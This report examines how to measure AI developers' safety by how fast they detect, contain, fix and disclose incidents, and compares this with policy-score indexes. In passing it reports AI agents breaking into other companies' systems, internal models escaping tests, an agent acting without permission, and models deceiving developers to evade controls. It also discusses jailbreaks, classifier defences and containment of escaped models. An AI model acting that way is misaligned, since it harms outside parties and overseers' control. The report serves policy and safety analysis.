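# Measuring AI developer safety by response speed rather than policy checklists

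## Two kinds of evidence about a developer's safety

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI), train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write software, answer questions in biology and chemistry, and increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers without a person directing each step. There are two kinds of evidence about how safely a developer operates. One is the documents in which it sets out what it will do. The other is its record when something has gone wrong, especially how long it took to notice the problem, cut off access, repair the fault and tell those affected. Most grading of developers so far relies on the documents.

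The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large frontier developers and have heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework.

### What the documents contain

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its models and applying safeguards when they become dangerous. Most frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and the developer tests its models against them. The developer commits to stronger protection for any model that reaches a threshold, both against theft and against users who try to extract dangerous help from it. Many developers also promise to halt deployment,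 or even development, if the protection is not ready in time.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and sorted their contents into nine elements. All twelve companies describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Nine of them set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development. None of the elements concerns how fast a developer will act after something has gone wrong; the only one about timing deals with when and how often to test models. California's SB 53 does require a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", but it sets no deadline for stopping the harm or repairing the fault.

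Frameworks also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's framework since February 2026, so a grade means little without the version it refers to. A policy score is a grade that an outside body gives a developer for its published safety documents and survey answers. The best-known scores come from the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit.

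### Jailbreaks, classifiers and incidents

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock only one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cyberattacks.

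One of the main defences is the classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones. To miss fewer dangerous requests, Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some that are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". This leads to over-blocking, in which a safeguard set too broadly refuses harmless requests. Over-blocking matters when measuring response speed because a developer in a hurry can close a jailbreak by blocking everything that resembles it.

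There is less agreement about what counts as a safety incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare existing definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts alleged harm and near harm. The OECD and the European Union's AI Act both define incidents by harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 has four categories of "critical safety incident", and three of them require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of AI systems that broke their limits, concludes that nearly every incident it covers appears to fall outside SB 53, though it leaves the legal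 question to a separate analysis. If so, measuring response times only for incidents reportable under SB 53 would leave very few cases.

A wider definition is more useful here, and it takes in three kinds of event:

- **Misuse by a user.** Someone obtains harmful help from a model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks.
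- **A safeguard failure.** The protection does not work, whether or not anybody has yet exploited the gap. A researcher's report of a working jailbreak belongs here.
- **A model acting outside its limits.** In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own internal cybersecurity tests, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts.

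The categories overlap, since misuse often begins with a safeguard failure.

### The four response times

The two kinds of evidence can diverge widely, as a small case involving xAI shows. xAI has a published framework, and METR found both deployment safeguards and accountability in it. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, sent a universal jailbreak to the email address that xAI gives for reporting problems with its models. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. By Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account, he received only an automated reply. Nobody could have learned this from reading the framework. However, this is one report from one researcher, and the lack of a further reply does not prove that xAI left the fault in place.

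Turning anecdotes like this into a measurement requires dates. A response time is the time between two defined events in the handling of a safety problem, the clock start and the clock stop. The Zero Day Initiative already tracks both for ordinary software. It passes reports of security flaws to the companies responsible, records the date of each report, and publishes an advisory once the company has shipped a fix. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses the time from report to advisory as the company's repair time. The paper acknowledges that this method is limited to flaws that were fixed and disclosed. A flaw still unrepaired when the data are collected is an open case, for which only a minimum time is known. If the analyst drops the open cases, the slowest companies look faster than they are.

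For AI developers four response times matter most. An invented incident shows how they fit together. A gang of thieves finds a jailbreak in a model that has been on sale for 30 days and uses it to write password-stealing software. The events fall in this order:

**First harm (day 0) → first sign (day 4) → recognition (day 9) → containment (day 10) → fix (day 16) → notice to victims (day 20) → public disclosure (day 45)**

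The first sign is an automated alert about one of the gang's accounts. Nobody reads it until day 9, when an employee recognises the misuse and discovers the jailbreak behind it. The company closes the accounts the next day and has a retrained classifier in place a week after the discovery.

| Response time | Clock start | Clock stop | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | First harmful act, or first sign of it | The developer recognises the problem | 9 days from first harm, 5 from first sign |
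| Time to revoke | Recognition | The account, agent or public concerned loses access | 1 day |
| Time to fix | Report or discovery of the jailbreak | A safeguard blocks the jailbreak on retest | 7 days |
| Time to disclose | Recognition | Notice to victims, authorities or the public, each counted separately | 11 days to victims, 36 to the public |

From day 10 to day 16, the gang's accounts are closed, but anyone else who knows the jailbreak can still use it. The exposure window, the period in which a weakness can be used for harm, therefore runs until the fix. It also starts before the first theft. If the weakness was there from the day the model went on sale, the window is 46 days, even though the company could truthfully advertise a response of one day.

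The timeline would need a separate mark for notice to the authorities. SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery, which would be day 24 here, although a password theft of this size would hardly qualify as a critical safety incident.

Real incidents vary in which events occur and in what order. A researcher may post a jailbreak online before the developer has heard of it, so that public disclosure comes first, and a safeguard failure may involve no harm at all. Containment also comes in degrees. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends that operators first reduce a suspect agent's freedom, for instance by pausing its tools or requiring human approval, and revoke its credentials. Anyone who reports a time to contain has to specify which of these steps marks the end of the measured period.

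Official forms do not yet settle how to measure response time. The European Commission's template for incident reports has fields for a start date, an end date and a date of detection, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that it does not formally define any of them. "End date" could mean the day of the fix or the day the harm ceased. The date of public disclosure can be just as ambiguous. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI made a first disclosure in July and on 26 August published an investigation that identified an internal research model as the main driver. The response time is much shorter if measured to the first disclosure rather than to the published investigation.

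### Why speed has become a live question

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each class after seeing a few examples. Researchers had hoped for years to build safeguards that would resist every attack, but Peng, Michael and colleagues noted that attackers had publicly broken even state-of-the-art defences within hours of release.

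Developers now speak in similar terms. In June 2026 the US government ordered restrictions that led Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it suspected "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider", so it relied in part on monitoring to "quickly detect and shut down any successful attacks". OpenAI has been less explicit about speed, but *GPT-5.6*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes its view that "no single safeguard is sufficient against determined or adaptive misuse". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a programme of jailbreak testing and remediation for its later model GPT-6 Astra, alongside training for greater resistance.

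Outside tests support the developers' pessimism. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. FAR.AI later tested four models, and two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood every attack it ran. Five days after FAR.AI published that result, Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's chief executive, Gleave, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

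If a company's case for safety rests partly on quick detection and shutdown, its framework cannot show how quick the company actually is. At present, outsiders mostly cannot find out either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the speed of developers' responses as opaque to policymakers and the public, and want an independent body to publish the time to fix for each model.

### Robustness and the speed of answers

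Robustness is how much effort an attacker needs to break a model, while response time is how long the developer takes to fix it. The two are easy to confuse, partly because testers also express robustness in hours. When AISI compared two models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier one with a publicly known technique and more than 7 hours to break the later one with a new jailbreak. A developer wants attacks to take a long time, but its own response should normally be quick. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports the attacker's effort in dollars instead. Finding an attack that worked in every domain tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and an estimated $14,000 or more for the two strongest models. Neither measure of effort shows how quickly the developer will fix the problem, which could take months for a model that took seven hours to break and less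 than a day for one that took ten minutes.

The benchmark that Peng and colleagues built for rapid response measures how well a defence blocks further attacks after seeing a given number of examples. This is useful, but it doesn't show how long a developer takes to respond. A company with an excellent method can still leave a report of an attack unread for a month.

Engineers also use "response time" for the delay before a model answers a user, usually a matter of seconds. This delay isn't directly related to safety, but shortening it can make safety checks less timely. Thorough checks are slow, so a developer that wants answers to appear at once may have to run some of them after the answer has gone out, and would then detect problems later.

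### Who would use the measurements

Regulators have to decide whether a developer met a legal deadline and, if not, whether to investigate. California's 15-day reporting deadline drops to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both periods start at discovery, and usually only the developer knows first-hand when that was. Published response times could also give legislators a basis for setting deadlines for fixes, a use that Barton-Cooper and Gleave envisage.

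A business or public body has to decide whether to buy access to a model, and what promises of notice and repair to write into the contract. FAR.AI suggests that governments make a minimum standard of safeguards a condition of public purchasing. Contracts could also set a maximum time to fix. It is unclear how much customers will demand. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says it is uncertain how far enterprise customers, insurers and investors will create a market for independent assessment.

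Insurers must choose whether to cover losses caused by AI, at what price, and with which exclusions. Some large insurers, including American International Group and W. R. Berkley, have asked regulators to let them limit their liability, according to S&P Global, citing the Financial Times. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that insurers need more than annual questionnaires answered in good faith, and proposes that they pool data on incidents and near misses. A questionnaire has much the same weakness as a policy score, because the company being judged supplies the answers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes liability cover as practically a prerequisite for doing business with enterprise clients, so the insurer's decision also affects the developer's sales.

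Researchers who find a jailbreak must decide whether to report it privately and how long to wait before publishing. In cybersecurity, researchers customarily waited a few months while the company fixed the flaw. A researcher who knew how long a developer had taken to fix past flaws could set a sensible publication date. Without that information, the researcher risks publishing too early, which gives attackers the method, or waiting indefinitely, which leaves users unaware of a flaw that the developer may never have fixed.

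## What policy scores measure and whether they predict less harm

A buyer, insurer or regulator who wants to compare AI developers today will mostly find policy scores. The AI Safety Index grades companies as a whole. SaferAI, a research nonprofit, scores the text of safety frameworks, and Guidelight AI Standards scores what companies have published about keeping control of their models. The methods differ, but all three depend heavily on what companies choose to publish.

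### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. Institute staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Most of the evidence is public, drawn from model documentation, research papers, company policies and news reports. The institute also sends the companies a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered for this edition. Sixteen of the questions are about whistleblowing policies, and the survey has no section on incident response.

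Seven outside experts then read the evidence, which for this edition ran up to 3 June 2026, and gave letter grades in the domains closest to their expertise. No formula links the indicators to those grades, so a reviewer can treat one indicator as decisive and pay little attention to the rest. The institute turns the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and averages the six domains. The older scores in the table come from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

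| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety Frameworks, 2026 | Current Harms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | C | C |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | D- | C- |
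| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | F | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) | F | F |

Small differences in this table mean very little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points, because a C+ starts at 2.3. The 2026 edition gives OpenAI both grades, a C in the tables and a C+ in the text. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the panel agreed on a company. Large gaps, such as the one between Google DeepMind in third place and Meta in fourth, deserve more trust.

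The index also measures more than policy. Its Current Harms domain includes reported incidents and results on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A few indicators have little to do with how safely a company operates, such as whether it answered the institute's own survey or endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. A reader who doesn't share them might reasonably use the domain grades and ignore the overall one.

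### Where incidents enter the index

Six of the 37 indicators touch on what happens when something goes wrong:

| Indicator | Domain | What reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Major Safety Incidents & Response | Current Harms | Publicly reported incidents with serious actual or potential harm, and the company's response to each |
| Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications | Information Sharing | Commitments to report serious incidents to governments and peers, and the record of doing so |
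| Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions | Existential Safety | Technical controls that detect and prevent misbehaviour by models in internal use |
| Bug Bounties for System Vulnerabilities | Risk Assessment | Rewards for people who find and disclose safety problems |
| Risk Treatment | Safety Frameworks | Containment, safeguards and continuous monitoring |
| Risk Governance | Safety Frameworks | Ownership of risks and oversight, along with disclosure of incidents |

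Only the first two deal directly with how a company handled actual incidents, and the first is new in this edition. If a reviewer weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, the two together would make up about 3.5% of the overall score (a ninth of one domain and a tenth of another). A company that went from an F to an A+ on both would gain 0.15 points.

None of the six definitions includes how quickly a company acts. Reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud with having "properly addressed" an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission, but a company could earn that comment whether it stopped the agent within an hour or after three weeks.

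### How wording becomes a percentage

SaferAI's method leaves much less to the reviewer's discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Each score is published with the passages that support it, the reasoning behind it and a suggestion for improvement.

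The Future of Life Institute's grading sheet *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (July 2025) applies criteria of this kind and shows how the scores are calculated. One group covers risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company says it will accept. xAI received 90% for stating a tolerance in words for most risks, 75% for putting it at least partly in numbers and 50% for putting it fully in numbers. The average, about 71%, counts for four fifths of the risk tolerance score. The other fifth grades the process by which the company set its tolerance, and every company got zero for that. xAI's risk tolerance score was 57%, compared with 7% for Anthropic and 3% for Google DeepMind. Risk tolerance makes up 35% of the risk analysis dimension, so xAI's statements about its tolerance supplied about 20 of the 31 percentage points it earned there. The dimension counts for a quarter of the total.

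Graders award all of these marks for written text. To score a procedure for escalating an incident to senior management, a grader would find the passage, quote it and compare it with the criterion, regardless of whether any employee had ever escalated anything. Stelling and colleagues list this among their limitations, and also note that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is.

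In the later study by Stelling and colleagues, every company, including xAI, scored below 25% on defining risk tolerance. Either xAI had changed its policy text or the graders had become stricter, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

Overall scores in that study ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The standard comes from industries with decades of practice, so a fairer comparison may be with what the companies have already shown to be possible. A framework that combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion would score 51%. The gap is widest in governance, where the best existing practices would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. Seven of the twelve companies score zero for involving internal auditors.

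### Guidelight's scores for containment

Guidelight's assessment of August 2026 comes closer to incident response than either of the others. It covers five companies and six practices: logging, the effectiveness of monitors, gated actions (steps an AI agent may take only with approval), circuit breaking (a mechanism for halting the system), third-party review, and a containment plan for a model that escapes its developer's control. Each practice gets a score from 0, "not implemented", to 5, "full implementation". Digital Matters' *An AI Containment Plan Is Held to a Lower Bar* (2026) reproduces the overall results:

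| Company | Overall score out of 5 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.50 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.50 | C+ |
| Google | 1.50 | D+ |
| xAI | 0.83 | D- |
| Meta | 0.67 | F |

These figures could be simple averages of six whole-number scores, since 0.83 is about five sixths and 0.67 is about four sixths. If Guidelight calculated them that way, Meta scored four points out of a possible thirty.

Guidelight accepted only public material as evidence for the containment plan, as it did for everything else. OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, and Anthropic scored near the bottom. One criticism was that Anthropic's August risk report doesn't list restricting a model's release among the steps the company might take if the model acted against the company's intentions. A company therefore gains credit by publishing which measures it would take. The labels on the scale overstate what the scores show.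 A zero is labeled "not implemented", which suggests that the company doesn't follow the practice, but it means only that Guidelight found no published account of it. Several companies said they have undisclosed measures.

According to Digital Matters, widely repeated press reports presented the containment scores as the overall result, which put Anthropic among the worst performers when it had tied for first overall. Anyone who uses policy scores in a contract or an insurance application should check the assessor's own table.

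### Why grade documents at all

Policy documents can be assessed before anything has gone wrong. This helps a customer deciding whether to sign with a company that released its first frontier model last month and has no incident record. Even an established developer may have handled dozens of jailbreaks but never a model that copies itself out of the company's servers. Its response times for jailbreaks are weak evidence of how it would handle such an escape, but its documents can reveal that it has no plan for one.

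Stelling and colleagues make this argument more generally. Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly by learning from accidents. But some harms from AI, such as a biological attack, could be irreversible or global in scale, leaving little chance to learn and try again. A measure based on incidents would come too late for those harms. This is probably the best reason to keep policy scores, and measuring ordinary incidents faster doesn't weaken it.

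Outsiders can also check a policy score. Someone who disagrees with one of SaferAI's 780 marks can look up the passage it is based on and dispute the mark. Most response times are harder to check because they start on a date that usually only the developer knows.

Finally, a published promise gives others something to enforce. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Legal scholars call this approach management-based regulation. The law requires a company to plan for its risks and document the plan, but largely leaves the choice of safeguards to the company. This is attractive because developers know their systems better than any regulator does, but inspectors may end up checking only that a plan exists, because that is much easier than finding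 out whether it works.

Scores may also change companies' behaviour, whether or not they predict it. The Future of Life Institute says it aims to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. Tegmark is not a neutral source, but the claim is plausible. A company under pressure to raise its score could improve its safeguards or only the wording of its policies.

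### Cheap text, silence and rewritten promises

Writing a commitment is much easier than keeping it. The index's reviewers found the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down because it had actively enforced a non-disparagement agreement. They could do this because the index also draws on investigative journalism. A grader who works only from a framework's text cannot check it against the company's conduct. The text is also often vague. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which makes these commitments hard to break.

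Treating undisclosed practices as absent creates the opposite error, because a developer with a fast, well-drilled response team will score badly if it says nothing about that team. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Z.ai, for instance, has no published framework, yet the index credits it with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure". Penalising secrecy may still be justified, since customers and regulators can't rely on safeguards they know nothing about, but the score then measures openness rather than risk.

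Mistral, which publicly releases its models' weights (the files needed to run and modify them), has a different complaint. It told Axios that the index penalises this approach because customers can build in their own safety controls. That fairly describes how responsibility shifts, but it doesn't explain why Mistral couldn't publish a framework for the part it still controls.

Developers also change their promises after being graded. Reviewers for the 2026 index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger thresholds. Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still kept the highest grade for its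 framework, and its overall score fell by only 0.01 from the previous edition. Improvements in other areas may have offset the weaker pledge, but a buyer who followed only the overall score would have missed one of the most important changes of the year. However, outsiders could notice the change only because the original promise was in writing.

### Whether a high score predicts less harm

No study appears to have tested whether AI developers with higher policy scores later have fewer or less serious incidents.

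The scores agree to some extent. Anthropic comes first, or joint first, in all of them, and both the index and Guidelight place Google behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of Meta and xAI. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because the graders read many of the same documents, so an overly favorable document can mislead all of them.

The index allows one rough comparison between documents and results. Converting the letters in the first table to numbers gives a correlation of about 0.7 between the Safety Frameworks and Current Harms grades. With nine companies, a correlation of 0.67 or more in either direction would occur by chance about one time in twenty, so the result is barely statistically significant. It also doesn't show that framework grades predict later harm, because the same panel graded both domains at the same time. A reviewer with a good opinion of a company may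 have been generous in both. There are also exceptions to the pattern, since Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework but did better on Current Harms than Meta, which has one.

Individual incidents can't show whether higher scores predict less harm. In July 2026, it emerged that models from the index's two top-ranked companies had escaped internal tests and hacked other companies, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. This looks bad for the ranking, but these companies also build some of the most capable models, and a less open company might never have disclosed such an incident. A proper test would take the scores from one date, count incidents over the following years under a single definition, and adjust for how capable and how widely used each company's models are. With only nine companies, such a test could detect only a very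 strong effect. Adding more editions of the index would help less than one might expect, because the leading companies' scores barely change between editions.

### What cybersecurity data suggest

Cybersecurity has far more companies to study. Bitsight sells security ratings based on signs such as open network ports, faulty encryption settings and software that lacks the latest patches. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan tested those ratings in *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* by comparing organisations that had suffered incidents with those that had not. Bitsight's *Marsh McLennan Study* puts the number of organisations at 365,000. The overall rating and 13 narrower measures correlated significantly with incidents. Bitsight reports that "patching cadence" ranked first among these 14 measures.

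Patching cadence is the closest measure here to a response time, although it also depends on how many of an organisation's systems have important vulnerabilities. It ranked first, which is encouraging for judging companies by speed. But Bitsight sells the measure, and Marsh McLennan has a cyber insurance business. In a sample of 365,000, even a correlation of 0.004 would be statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't show how useful a measure is. Unlike patching cadence, some of the other measures, such as malware infections, are themselves signs of a break-in and would correlate with incidents almost by definition. But patching cadence may reflect good management in general, in which case faster patching by a badly run company would prevent fewer incidents than the correlation suggests.

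Marsh McLennan also scored security practices by how strongly they are associated with lower risk. In its 2023 release, carried by Business Wire, patching high-severity flaws across the whole organisation within seven days scored 2.19. InsuranceNewsNet's *Groundbreaking Research From Marsh McLennan Reveals Direct Link* lists the same score for logging and monitoring, and 2.23 for advanced security software on individual devices. Patching speed is therefore one useful practice among several. An outsider can't easily see whether a company patches every machine within a week, so these figures probably rest at least partly on what companies told Marsh McLennan. If so, they support using questionnaires, at least when the questions are as specific as whether a company patches within seven days.

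The two sets of figures support the view that prompt repair goes with lower risk. Neither compares questionnaire answers with outside measurements for the same companies, so they do not show that observing speed works better than asking companies about it.

Official graders in cybersecurity are wary of equating a score with safety. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US federal agencies, rate each agency's security programme on a maturity scale. The *FY 2025 IG FISMA Metrics Evaluation Guide* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lets them judge a programme effective even if it falls short of level 4, "managed and measurable". It also encourages them to look at the practical effect of weak controls, as part of a shift away from compliance.

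It is uncertain how far any of this applies to AI developers. An organisation that patches its computers usually installs a fix that someone else wrote, and it mainly protects itself. An AI developer has to devise its own fix for a jailbreak, may block harmless requests by doing so, and does this mostly to protect people outside the company.

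## When a faster response reduces harm

In the cybersecurity data, prompt patching went with fewer incidents, but a correlation doesn't explain when a day saved is worth having. A simple calculation helps. The harm done through a jailbreak is roughly the number of successful misuses per day, times the number of days it works, times the average harm of each success. Many fixes are imperfect, so the misuse that still gets through afterwards has to be added:

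**Harm ≈ (r × W × h) + (s × r × L × h)**

Here r is the number of successful misuses per day before any fix, W is the length of the exposure window up to the first fix, and h is the harm per success. The second half is the leak after that fix, where s is the share of misuse that still succeeds and L is how many days this continues.

Suppose that people successfully misuse a model 40 times a day, and that each success does the same harm. Three possible responses compare as follows:

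| Response | Misuses before the first fix | Misuses after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fix on day 7 | 280 | 0 | 280 |
| Partial fix on day 2, with 20% getting through for 30 more days | 80 | 240 | 320 |
| The same partial fix on day 2, then a full fix on day 7 | 80 | 40 | 120 |

A company that shipped only the partial fix would report a time to fix of two days but allow more misuse than a company that took a week to ship a full one. With these numbers, the partial fix allows less misuse only if a full fix follows it within 25 days, or if it lets through less than about 17% of attempts over the 30 days. A single retest might not expose the difference, because if each attempt has a 20% chance of getting through, the partial fix would pass four times out of five. Companies could therefore use partial fixes to improve their figures without improving their safeguards.

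The policy in the third row is usually the best. A developer can put up a rough block immediately and keep working on a better one, as long as nobody stops measuring the response time when the rough block goes up.

The harm a weakness causes depends on how often it is misused as well as how long it stays open. In the invented case of the password thieves, the weakness was open for 46 days, but nobody exploited it for the first 30. If the gang was the only user of the jailbreak, closing its accounts 10 days after the exploitation began ended the harm, and leaving the weakness open for six more days did no further damage.

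### How quickly the misuse spreads

When misuse holds steady at 40 cases a day, each day of delay adds the same number of cases, but when misuse spreads from person to person, later days add more. If it starts at 5 cases a day and doubles daily, a fix after six days allows 315 cases and a fix after seven allows 635, so the seventh day adds more than the first six combined.

Researchers have studied this problem most closely on social media. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, modelled how much harm a platform prevents by removing a harmful post after a given delay. A post provokes replies and reshares, some of them harmful, and these provoke more. In the model, a harmful post's potential harm, n\*, is the average number of further harmful posts it directly generates, and the content half-life is the time a post takes to generate half of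 its direct responses.

If n\* is below 1, the chain eventually dies out, and its average length, counting the original post, is 1/(1 − n\*). Removing the post after a delay Δ stops it from generating anything more, which lowers n\* to a smaller number, n\*Δ. Schneider and Rizoiu assume that the platform also removes every harmful descendant after the same delay. The share of harmful descendants avoided is then:

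**Harm reduction = (n\* − n\*Δ) / (1 − n\*Δ)**

They estimated n\* and half-life from about 758,000 tweets on two contentious topics. For posts tagged #climatescam, the median n\* was 0.75 and the median half-life was about 7.5 minutes. A harmful post that isn't removed therefore leads to a chain of four on average. Removing it after 24 hours cuts n\* to about 0.65 and the chain to about 2.8, a reduction of 29%. The American nationalist hashtags had a lower n\*, 0.44, and a half-life of about 14 minutes. For those, the same 24-hour limit reduced the chain by only 13%.

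The table gives their results for 24 hours, along with what their formula yields for the same medians at two other delays:

| Removal after | #climatescam | #americafirst and #americansfirst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 20% | 9% |
| 24 hours | 29% | 13% |
| 1 hour | 47% | 23% |

A 24-hour limit reduces harm even though half of the direct responses arrive within minutes, because the rest arrive over a very long time. About 14% of the direct responses to a typical #climatescam post are still to come after a day, and each would start its own chain of responses if the post stayed up. Removal therefore prevents a larger share of the harm when content is more contagious. It also prevents a larger share when the half-life is longer, because more of the harm is still to come when the platform acts.

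These results come from a model that assumes harmful and harmless posts on a topic spread in the same way. Other studies also find that the early hours matter most, but their estimates of the effect differ widely. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, another modelling study, found that stopping a topic completely within 30 minutes cut total posts by 93.8%, while doing so after four hours cut them by 55.6%. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) examined Facebook around the 2021 attack on the US Capitol and found that 90% of all engagement with a post came within 30 hours. It estimated that Facebook's removal of older posts, which began nearly a week after the attack, disrupted less than 1% of future engagement.

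*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combined a simulation with about 513,000 records of illegal content that five platforms had removed. When the average delay was under nine hours, removal eliminated at least about 95% of the illegal content in circulation. With an average delay of a day, it reduced views of such content by only about 60%, and beyond 46 days it barely reduced the amount in circulation. The platforms' estimated average delays ranged from 6 days at TikTok to 286 days at YouTube.

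These percentages shouldn't be applied to AI, because a tweet can spread in minutes, whereas a criminal who sees a new jailbreak still has to decide what to do with it. But the studies do suggest that the value of a faster fix depends on how fast the jailbreak is spreading. If it has just appeared on a popular forum, hours may matter. If everyone likely to use it already has it, misuse may continue at a steady rate, and each day saved prevents about the same amount of harm. If the attackers have already finished, a fix mainly protects against the next group.

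### Blocking a jailbreak after one example

A developer can respond quickly only if it can turn a newly discovered attack into a working defence. Peng and colleagues studied this problem in 2024. Their benchmark uses six kinds of jailbreak against three models, including GPT-4o, each behind a classifier that screens incoming requests. After the defence has adapted to one or a few examples of each kind, the benchmark tests it on new attacks of the same kind and on altered versions. It also counts how many harmless requests the system refuses.

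All five defences they tested rely on a step called proliferation, in which a language model takes an observed jailbreak and writes many similar ones aimed at other harmful requests. The defences differ in how they use this material:

- retraining the classifier on it
- writing text patterns that match the attacks
- training a simpler statistical classifier on numerical representations of the prompts
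- showing the existing classifier the most similar known attacks alongside each request
- adding a reminder to the user's prompt that steers the model away from harmful answers

Retraining the classifier worked best. After one example of each kind of attack, the success rate fell more than 240-fold for attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold for altered versions. Text patterns also worked well against the original attacks but lost much more of their effect against altered ones. When the classifier was retrained without generated examples, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average across the original and altered sets, compared with about 1.3% when the language model made 1,000 attempts at new examples for each kind of attack.

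All five methods increased refusals of harmless requests, by margins that Peng and colleagues considered acceptable. Retraining the classifier increased them least, partly because the researchers had adjusted its threshold to keep refusals at the old level. They also trained and tested the classifier on harmless requests from the same collection of real chats, which the original classifier had probably never seen. Some of the retrained classifier's advantage may therefore come from familiarity with that collection, and a developer's own customers might notice more refusals of harmless requests.

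The altered versions are the better guide to real use, since an attacker whose jailbreak stops working will usually change it. Even the 15-fold drop doesn't translate directly into 15 times less misuse, because it applies to each attempt, and an attacker who can try 15 times as often may succeed as often as before. This kind of fix therefore works much better when the developer also closes accounts that make repeated attempts. The experiment also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak after it happened, and it started from known examples.

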